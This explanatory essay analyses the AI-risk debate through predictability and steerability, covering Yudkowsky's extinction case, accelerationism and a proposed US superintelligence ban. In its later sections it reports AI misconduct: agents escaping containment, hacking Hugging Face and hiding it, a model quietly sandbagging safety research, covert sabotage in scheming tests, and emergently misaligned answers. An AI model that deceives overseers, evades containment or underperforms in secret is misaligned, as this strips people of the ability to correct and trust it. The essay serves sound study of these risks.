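# Predictability and steerability in disagreements about AI risk

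## Two questions behind the dispute over AI risk

The dispute over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity, how likely that is, and what companies and governments should do about it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's power over its future.

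Informed people differ enormously on the size of that risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about it. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts), put it at 0.12%.

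In 2026 the disagreement became a fight over policy. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in August AI companies were sending Washington rival blueprints for superintelligence. The companies disagreed over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that by mid-September several AI chief executives were calling for a slowdown. According to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026), President Trump saw this as a threat to America's lead over China.

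### The camps

Journalists often describe the dispute as a single spectrum. Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026) puts accelerationists at one end, "doomers" at the other and the big AI companies at various points between. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) instead describes a range of competing voices, which is probably more accurate. Four positions come up often enough to need an introduction.

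Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that any superintelligence built with current techniques will kill everyone. According to the Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, they see a global treaty that enforces shutdowns as the only solution and most current safety research as a distraction from it.

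Accelerationists, of whom the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best known, want AI developed as fast as possible. Their central argument is that people are dying now of cancer and Alzheimer's disease, which advanced AI could help cure, so every precaution that slows the work also has victims. According to Vox, many accelerationists also dismiss the catastrophe scenarios as science fiction and suspect large AI companies of wanting regulation because it would burden smaller rivals.

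A third group thinks nobody can confidently predict how AI will develop, even over the next few years. Cosmos Institute places Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen in this group. They think rules written today would tie society to unreliable forecasts, and that regulations are hard to undo. They would rather people respond to AI's actual harms as they occur, through courts, standards bodies, disclosure rules and experiments by individual states.

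Others also find the future uncertain but draw the opposite conclusion. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern AI, want governments to be ready to license the most advanced development and to order pauses when worrying capabilities appear. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, roughly fits this group. He believes AI could wipe out humanity unless companies and governments guide it carefully, and he asks for transparency rules first, with stronger ones if evidence of specific dangers builds up.

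AI researchers are on both sides of the dispute. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that more than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, and names Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as well-known scientists who hold the opposite view. "Safety advocate" is also a broad term, covering anyone who thinks that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants development constrained, slowed or stopped for that reason. It includes both Yudkowsky and Bengio.

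### The reduction claim

The parties may disagree because they hold different beliefs about predictability (how far anyone can foresee the course of AI) and steerability (how far anyone can change it). The reduction claim is that disputes about AI risk come down to these differences. It has no canonical statement or author and is best treated as a hypothesis. Similar ideas include the investor Peter Thiel's matrix of definite and indefinite attitudes to the future, and Cosmos Institute's reading of the dispute as one about how to reason under radical uncertainty.

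A hypothesis like this is only interesting if something could show it to be wrong. Several kinds of evidence would:

- Two people hold the same beliefs about predictability and steerability and still want opposite policies, because they value different things. Some accelerationists, for instance, say that humanity need not fear a successor species. No forecast would settle a disagreement with them.
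- People with very different beliefs on the two questions want the same policy. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has drawn more than 70,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Somebody certain of doom can sign that, and so can somebody who merely doubts that anyone knows enough.
- Someone changes their mind on one of the two questions and nothing else moves. In that case the question was not a crux for them, a crux being a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute.
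- Some third belief predicts people's positions better than these two do.

If "predictability" and "steerability" are defined so broadly that every belief about AI counts as a belief about one or the other, the claim is true but useless. To avoid this, the claim has to specify what is being predicted and what is being steered.

### Foreseeing what?

Predictability is how accurately someone can foresee an outcome. For AI, the outcome might be what future systems will be capable of, how a given system will behave, or what AI will do to society. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper proposing predictability as a research field, describes a similar range, from whether a single system will answer one user's query well to where the whole field of AI will stand several years ahead.

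Success at one of these does not carry over to the others. A company planning a large training run can estimate the new model's test scores from the computing power, the data and the size of the model, but not how the model will treat a strange request, still less what will happen to employment. Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, gave an example of people moving from one kind of prediction to another. A chart by the evaluation organisation METR showed the length of tasks that AI could complete doubling about every seven months, and some readers extrapolated it to month-long tasks by 2030. Others objected that the chart used a 50% success rate and covered only isolated software and reasoning problems. Both sides could accept the curve and still disagree, as they did, about how well it predicted useful work outside the test.

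The same split helps show where the camps disagree. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* notes that "boosters" and "doomers" both expect very fast progress, with something like AGI a real possibility within a few years, while "realists" reject that forecast. So an accelerationist and Yudkowsky may agree quite closely about capabilities but disagree about how the resulting systems will behave.

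The level of detail at which a system is predictable also matters. In one example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a customer asks a language model for a marketing speech and wants the wording to be a surprise, but also wants to be sure beforehand that it will contain nothing offensive. In another, six self-driving systems have the same average performance, 62.5%, but fail in different conditions, which the average doesn't show. How winding the road is explains nearly all of one system's failures, and fog explains nearly all of another's. For two more, no simple combination of road and weather explains the failures. A passenger in the first car can travel in reasonable safety by avoiding mountain roads, but a passenger in one of the last two has no simple way to tell which trips are risky.

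Predictability is not good in itself, though. The paper points out that a system that always produces the worst possible result is perfectly predictable. Likewise, someone who is sure of disaster believes the future is highly predictable.

Another important distinction in this dispute is between the path, which is the sequence of events leading to an outcome, and the endpoint, which is the outcome itself. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two illustrations from Yudkowsky and Soares. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery player will choose or which will be drawn, but the player will almost certainly lose. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will be ten minutes later, but the ice will certainly have melted. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the endpoint but not the path, which is why they can write a detailed story of human extinction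 and then state, in *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the story "isn't a prediction".

The path can also be easier to predict than the endpoint. Anyone can read the schedule for each round of a tennis tournament without knowing who will win. Similarly, an AI forecaster might be right about the next three generations of models and have no idea what kind of society will result. So someone who calls AI unpredictable may be talking only about the path, which doesn't contradict a claim about the endpoint. Whether superintelligence resembles the ice cube is a separate question. We can safely predict that the ice cube will melt because nearly every arrangement its molecules could reach is a melted one, and a forecast of extinction needs a comparable reason.

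### Steering what, and who steers?

Steerability is how much feasible human action changes the outcome. An outcome can be predictable without being steerable. Forecasters can tell days ahead roughly where a hurricane will come ashore, but nobody can turn it aside. Similarly, *Predicting the Future (of Life)* (Aguirre, 2016) gives the date of an eclipse in the year 2522, which nobody can change. Steerability also depends on which outcome is being considered. People cannot change a hurricane's path, but they can greatly reduce the number of deaths by evacuating the coast.

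Steering AI can mean steering a single system or the development of AI as a whole. Steering a single system means being able to stop it, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls control. Steering the development of AI means changing which systems get built, by whom and how fast. A person can think one kind of steering is possible and the other is not. An engineer may be confident that she can align her own company's model but see no way to stop a careless competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares hold nearly the opposite view. They think that nobody can align a superintelligence with present methods, but that governments could still forbid everyone to build one.

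Another question is who can steer AI development. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its model Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department soon reached an agreement with OpenAI for classified work. Vox concludes that one company's restraint may matter little if another will supply what it withholds. The same article reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models once their capabilities exceeded its ability to understand and control them, citing competitive pressure and the lack of regulation. A single company can clearly steer its own conduct, but it has much less influence over the direction of the whole industry. A government presumably has more influence over the industry than a single company does.

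Two announcements of 30 November 2026 fall on different sides of this distinction. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei said Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. That is one company changing the schedule for one model, although Amodei also called for a "speed limit" on AI development generally. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as a starting point for shared standards, and such limits require many parties to cooperate.

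Haggstrom, in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, observes that few people argue consistently for developing AI as fast as possible or for halting it abruptly, and that most talk of steering the technology wisely. They agree less than it seems, because they may have different ideas of who would do the steering and what would be steered. People who share every technical belief about AI may also disagree about what is feasible. Governments could physically switch off every large data centre in the world, but whether they could ever agree to do so is a political judgement.

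### Four cases in numbers

A numerical example helps distinguish predictability from steerability. The measures and probabilities used here are invented for illustration.

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe by default, meaning if nobody does anything new. Uncertainty about the default outcome can then be its entropy, a standard measure from information theory:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

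Entropy is zero when catastrophe is certain to happen or certain not to, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability of catastrophe is 50%. Steerability can be defined as how much the best feasible action lowers that probability compared with doing nothing.

| Risk by default | Risk after the best action | Uncertainty (bits) | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
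| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 |

In the first case, disaster is nearly certain and nothing helps, as with the hurricane. In the second, disaster is just as likely by default, but there is an excellent remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a treaty only makes sense on something like the second view, though people often take them to hold the first. In the third case, nobody knows what will happen and nobody can affect it. In the fourth, the default outcome is just as uncertain, but a remedy is available. This is closest to Bengio's and Amodei's outlook. So you can't infer from someone's forecast whether they think action is worthwhile.

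One of the device's defects is a problem for the reduction claim itself. Entropy is symmetrical, so a default risk of 0.05 gives 0.29 bits, the same as a default risk of 0.95. By this measure, an accelerationist who is confident that all will be well and a safety advocate who is equally confident of extinction agree on how predictable the endpoint is. Explaining their disagreement also requires knowing which outcome each of them expects, and the bare claim doesn't allow for that.

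Entropy also measures how sure a person is, not how accurate they are. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 0.50 and a forecaster announces 0.95. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a larger penalty the less probability a forecaster assigned to what happened, the expected penalty is about 2.2 bits. A forecaster who admitted ignorance and said 0.50 would receive a penalty of 1 bit. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* avoids this problem by defining unpredictability as the lowest expected penalty that any predictor could achieve with a given amount of data and computing. Some of the penalty may be unavoidable. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, even a forecaster who knows the exact bias receives an average penalty of about 0.88 bits per toss, which is the coin's entropy. On this definition, predictability depends partly on the world and partly on the forecaster's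 resources, so an outcome may become more predictable as methods improve.

The last column has a smaller defect. An action cannot remove more risk than there was to begin with, so 0.85 and 0.40 are not quite comparable. The first action removes 89% of the default risk and the second removes 80%, so they are much closer when measured as shares.

### Why steering needs some foresight

The table assumes that people know which action is best. Often they do not. Suppose that the default risk is 0.5 and that there are two levers. One cuts the risk to 0.1 and the other raises it to 0.9, and nothing on the outside distinguishes them. The outcome is highly steerable in the sense that human action can move it a long way. But somebody who picks a lever at random faces an average risk of

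0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

which is no better than leaving both alone. Now give the same person a clue that identifies the good lever 75% of the time. The risk falls to

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A perfect clue would bring it down to 0.1. A poor clue, which provides only about 0.19 of the 1 bit needed to tell the levers apart for certain, achieves the first 0.2 of that improvement. So the power to change things is useless without any foresight, but steering requires far less than full knowledge of the future.

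Someone using the clue also can't tell from it whether catastrophe would come if nobody acted. They can only use it to forecast what would follow from a particular choice. Aguirre makes the general point that almost every decision implicitly contains a prediction of what each option will lead to. "AI is unpredictable" is most likely to mislead here, because it could mean either that nobody knows where AI is heading by default, which is no argument against steering, or that nobody knows what a given law or treaty would do, which is a very serious one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites the corresponding view about single systems, that predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control. Beliefs about predictability and steerability are therefore distinct but not independent.

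How reliable the clue must be depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the good lever instead cuts the risk only to 0.3 and the bad one raises it to 0.95, the clue has to be right about 69% of the time before pulling either lever beats doing nothing. Acting on a clue that is right 60% of the time raises the risk to 0.56. Ball and Cowen's worry about premature rules is roughly similar, in that a right rule would bring modest gains, a wrong one would do large and lasting harm, and the evidence about which it will be is weak.

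Their remedy is to wait and learn. In the original example, if waiting improves the clue from 75% to 95%, the risk falls to 0.14, less than half the risk from acting early. This holds only if the levers keep their force during the wait. The technology scholar David Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology tends to be hardest to change by the time its effects are clear. If the delay halves the force of both levers, so that one gives a risk of 0.3 and the other 0.7, acting on the better clue leaves a risk of 0.32, slightly higher than the risk from acting early on the poorer clue.

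## The view that superintelligence would be fatal and can only be refused

Waiting for better evidence helps only if people survive their mistakes and can act on what they learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and University of Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy think that a serious mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it, and that no method now in sight would prevent such a mistake. In their view, people can therefore steer only whether anyone builds such a system.

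### A predictable winner

Yudkowsky and Soares compare predicting a superintelligence's behavior to predicting a game against Stockfish 17, a chess program. An amateur can't predict the program's moves, because doing so would require playing at least as well as it does, but can safely predict who will win. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that the same applies to AI acting in the real world. As a system becomes more capable, its individual steps become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

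As with the melting ice cube, we can predict the endpoint but not the path. This holds in chess even though everyone knows the rules, because nobody can work out all their consequences, and the stronger player has worked out more of them. When the engine seems to blunder, the amateur should usually conclude that he has missed something.

Yampolskiy turned a similar idea into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. This contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than any human. The proof rules out only complete, step-by-step prediction, so a person could still predict who wins.

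In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argued that full control is impossible too. If a system carries out orders literally, it will do harm whenever an order omits something the speaker took for granted. If it acts on its own judgement of what people would want, they are no longer in control. Compromises between the two give up some safety and some control. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a superintelligence can be controlled.

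A more formal impossibility result comes from Alfonseca and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program is safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the result in an essay on whether anyone can predict what advanced AI will do. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no general method can solve. An AI could be designed to run an arbitrary program and start hurting people if that program stops. A universal safety checker applied to this AI would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

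Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators, because they need to check only the programs they write. The authors therefore offer an argument about particular systems. They say that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. If a simple procedure could predict whether a very intelligent system would do harm, the system could run that procedure on itself and learn the result before deliberating. They conclude that no such procedure exists. This argument seems weaker than it looks, because its premise concerns certainty. A checker that was right 99.9% of the time would not contradict the premise, and most engineering relies on tests of that kind.

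These arguments also support a different conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares's. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that if the prediction problem has no solution, nobody can predict the results of AGI. That may be a good reason not to build AGI, but it is not a reason to expect extinction in particular. To get from "nobody can guarantee safety" to "everyone will die", Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument about what the system would be trying to do.

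### Why the goals would be wrong

Their argument starts from how developers make AI. AI systems are "grown, not crafted", in the book's phrase, quoted in Lawfare's review. Engineers don't write a goal into a language model. They set up billions of numbers and use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's score. This strengthens anything that raises the score, whether or not the engineers would have chosen it.

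A crude substitute for the intended goal is often the easiest way to raise the score. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the book's website, gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts without knowing that winter is coming or that hoarding benefits their genes. Natural selection produced this impulse long before any squirrel could have made a plan. Such impulses can be very narrow. For example, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore leaks they can see.

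Training data can also fit several goals equally well. If people reward a model for answers they like, the data fit both "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user press thumbs-up". Yudkowsky and Soares think current models have learned something closer to the second, and cite chatbots that flattered users even when this contributed to psychosis.

A substitute goal can work well for a long time and fail when circumstances change. Sweetness was a good guide to nutrition for early humans, but people later became clever enough to make food far sweeter than anything their ancestors ate, and much of it is bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same with AI. A system's goals may lead it to do what its makers want while it has few options, then lead it to do something else once it can invent new ones.

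The last step in the argument is that an AI with strange goals would kill people, even if it didn't hate them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". A superintelligence would understand human values, but on this account that wouldn't prevent the deaths, because understanding a value doesn't make a system act on it.

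### Why a first failure would be final

Engineers usually get complicated machines to work by letting early versions fail. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that this won't work for superintelligence (ASI), which he compares to a space probe that nobody can reach to repair. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they couldn't send another update to fix the mistake.

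His other main example, about testing, is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. NASA also understood the physics of its probe far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar comparison with the Mars Polar Lander, another lost spacecraft.

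Yudkowsky argues that the difficulty is worse with AI because the system may know which situation it is in. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because a dishonest person would return the ten and wait. Likewise, every safe experiment uses an AI too weak to take over, so it doesn't show how an AI will behave when it is strong enough.

Critics agree that there will be a first time when failure could be fatal, but they dispute how much people can learn beforehand. A commenter on *Irretrievability* quoted three researchers on this question. Paul Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to provide a great deal of feedback. Sam Marks notes that models may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, and Joe Carlsmith notes that developers still learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he never denied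 any of this, only that people will learn enough.

In an exchange under *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. He argued that however slowly it grows, and however much its keepers learn while it is harmless, at some point they must use lessons from a dragon that couldn't burn the city to manage one that can. Buck Shlegeris, who researches ways of controlling untrusted AI, replied that a difference between the conditions of testing and use doesn't show that the lessons will fail, because that depends on which conditions change. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. He agreed that the change Yudkowsky described is frightening if the AI is acting against its developers, since it would then hide its intentions until it could win.

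Yudkowsky then supposed that two dozen things change between the safe regime and the dangerous one. Developers see early signs of twelve and imagine six more, which leaves six surprises. Whether the safety methods survive all six depends heavily on their chance of surviving each one, as some invented numbers show. If that chance is 90% and independent for each surprise, they survive all six with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 99% each, the figure is 94%, and at 50% it is under 2%. Neither side has measured such probabilities, and they can't be estimated from the space probes. The probes show that careful people sometimes fail on a first attempt, but not that failure is nearly certain here.

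### Does the chess comparison carry over?

Everyone knows that Stockfish's goal is to win at chess. An amateur facing a superhuman player of an unknown game could predict that the player would achieve its goal, but not whether he would mind the result. In chess, a win for one side is always a loss for the other. The comparison with chess therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would be effective, but leaves open whether its success would hurt anyone. It also assumes an even start. A strong human can beat an engine that begins without its queen, and people would begin with control of the power stations, factories and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence would overcome that handicap, but the comparison can't show that it would.

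Knowledge of goals is also hard to separate from knowledge of behaviour. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. If it were released into the world with red paint, it might start painting the ground, because it had actually learned to like red floors. Its developers could discover this only by predicting or observing what it does outside the maze.

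Yudkowsky and Soares may reply that they don't need to know the goal, only that it won't be what people want. That seems to require much less knowledge, and in one sense it does. If there are a million possible goals and ten are acceptable, a goal drawn at random will be unacceptable 99.999% of the time, and the forecaster needn't know anything about the other 999,990.

Even if most possible goals are unacceptable, training could still reliably produce an acceptable one, because it doesn't pick goals at random. Someone can predict that an AI's goal will be "not what we want" without knowing what the goal will be, but only if they know how strongly training pulls towards acceptable goals. Proponents rely on an analogy with evolution to judge how strong that pull is, and a single analogy is a weak basis for near-certainty.

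"Not what we want" also covers many outcomes in which people survive. A superintelligence might be vain or wasteful, or might run the world in a way most people dislike. Extinction would follow only if its goals also gave it reason to use nearly everything people need, and it cared too little about people to leave them a share. This is an additional claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares also argue for. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses the whole case as thought experiments and unexamined premises. That is too quick, since no one can safely run the decisive experiment, but the number of premises is a fair reason for less confidence than the book's title expresses.

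### Correction and human values

One reply is that developers have much more control over training than natural selection had over humans. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) discusses Yudkowsky's example of ice cream. Humans evolved without ice cream, so natural selection could not act against a taste for it. Developers who see a model behaving badly can penalise that behaviour directly. Evolution also worked through genes, which only indirectly shape what a brain learns, whereas developers adjust the model itself. Pope expects advances in capability to create ordinary engineering problems and to leave existing alignment methods mostly working.

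His point weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't address the worry about behaviour that developers can't see. They can penalise flattery they recognise, but they will reward it if they mistake it for helpfulness.

Another reply is that language models learn from human writing, and a model that predicts this writing well has to represent what people value, including small matters of tact and fairness. Developers then train it to behave like a decent and helpful person, using ideas it already has. On this view, the training text has already brought the model close to the goal of caring about people, so developers don't have to find that goal among a vast number of others. Yudkowsky answers that understanding a value differs from holding it, which is correct as a matter of logic. Whether a model that understands human values also holds them in practice depends on what training does,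 and there is some evidence about that.

### What developers have managed to foresee and correct

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users absurdly. The company's tests and trials had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was wrong. OpenAI had failed to foresee the problem but fixed it quickly, and began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

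Researchers found the same combination in a laboratory. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Later in 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported that training on about 120 good examples brought the rate in such a model back to zero. This gives some support to the reply about human text. The model seems to have learned a general idea of good and bad character that a little training can push either way, which makes it easier to correct but also easier to spoil by accident.

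The most encouraging figures come from a study of deception, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research taught two models to reason about written rules against covert action, such as secretly sabotaging a task. In tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the trained models more often remarked that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that this suspicion itself improved behaviour. Some of the gain may therefore disappear outside tests, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's example of the ten-dollar loan.

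Small rates also matter when companies run models in large numbers. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 0.4% chance of acting covertly, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did. The tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower, but a single failure by a powerful agent could be enough to cause a disaster.

The failures of 2026 were larger. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it went against their supervisors' instructions. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged security lapses with their own systems. In November OpenAI reported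 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

So developers have been fairly good at correcting bad behaviour once they notice it, and much worse at foreseeing it. Pope can cite the corrections, though Yudkowsky can reply that each came after a failure that people survived. In the exchange under *The Problem*, Yudkowsky asked how many new failures it would take before his critics expected another. Shlegeris replied that if developers found methods that kept working as models slowly grew capable enough to replace AI researchers, those methods would probably also work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. Developers could partly check that prediction as they go. The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against it, because more capable agents produced a more serious failure, but one incident doesn't establish a trend.

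### Steering the decision to build

In the earlier table, the case closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's view had a remedy that cut the risk from 0.95 to 0.10. If that remedy is a working global ban, and the best feasible safety research would cut the risk only to 0.94, then steerability is 0.85 for the decision to build a superintelligence and 0.01 for the system itself.

These numbers explain why someone might back a treaty that looks politically hopeless. If a ban has only a 10% chance of working, and otherwise leaves the risk at 0.95, the average risk is

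0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.865

which is still well below 0.94. Now suppose instead that safety research could reduce the risk to 0.30. Even a ban with a 50% chance of working, which gives an average risk of 0.525, would be the worse bet. So two people with the same default forecast may disagree about policy because one has more faith in safety research, as the reduction claim would lead you to expect.

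Yudkowsky wrote that if companies could make superintelligence safe with a couple of extra years of testing, society might be able to give them that time with less sacrifice than a worldwide shutdown would require. But he thinks the companies would fail anyway. He doubts that even two-thirds of their solutions would carry over to the dangerous regime, and thinks two-thirds would not be enough.

The high score for steering the decision depends on politics, and the chess and space-probe arguments aren't relevant to it. Governments would have to reach an agreement, detect cheating and keep the agreement in force while the temptation to break it grew. They have banned or paused other technologies, with mixed results.

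### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*The Problem* proposes that nobody build superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. A bill in the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposes something similar. Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced it on 3 September 2026, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented it on 23 September. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in the United Kingdom has the same aim.

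The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people would call AI that only matches humans AGI, so the ban covers less capable AI than its name suggests. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

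Supporters of the bill to ban superintelligence don't all share Yudkowsky's forecast. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong, and that nobody should take the gamble. They differ on how predictable the outcome is but want the same law, which is weak evidence against the reduction claim.

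Some people who take the danger seriously still oppose the bill or hold back from supporting it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that others, including people in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives that objection some force, because if a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, an American ban protects Americans only if it slows the leading developers or helps bring about a wider agreement.

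Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to how the bill is drafted. The bill would outlaw any system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, among them the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Its sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would ban systems now in use. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Someone who expects the first failure to be final needs a law that acts before the harm occurs, which makes such breadth hard to avoid, but it is a serious drawback for anyone less certain. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Reason notes that the original bill never defines the term.

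The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a new AI agency and is open to a pause lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he calls a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and says it would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more powerful general systems only after showing a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they can align and control those systems. If Yudkowsky is right, no developer could pass that test for a long time, so the rule would work as a ban as long as the authority could not be fooled. A developer could eventually pass it if he is wrong, and Congress would not have to repeal anything.

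## The accelerationist view that advanced AI is coming and should be hastened

Many accelerationists think competition will produce advanced AI whatever laws anyone passes. They reject the assumption behind every proposal for a ban, that governments could stop AI if they agreed to. They also think advanced AI will do enormous good and that people should hasten it. The belief that advanced AI is inevitable is older than their movement, and Vernor Vinge, who gave it its classic form, was uneasy about the prospect.

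### Why Vinge and Kurzweil thought nobody could stop it

Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's earliest example of *Singularity* is from a piece he published in *Omni* in January 1983. In it, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding".

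In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. He expected such an intelligence to speed up progress, including the development of still more intelligent machines. The statistician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

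Vinge then argued that competition would defeat any attempt to stop the work. Each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that banning it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model.

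Vinge was not confident of a good result. He listed human extinction among the possibilities, and wrote that he would sometimes feel more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. He thought people could steer events somewhat by choosing the initial conditions, though, as with starting an avalanche, it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) tried to generalize the hardware trend into a law of history. He argued that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so the pace of progress doubles about every decade. With a steady doubling, a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take about 30 years. Kurzweil says 25, presumably because he thinks the doubling is itself speeding up. Much of his evidence comes from 49 calculators and computers built across the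 twentieth century. The computing speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

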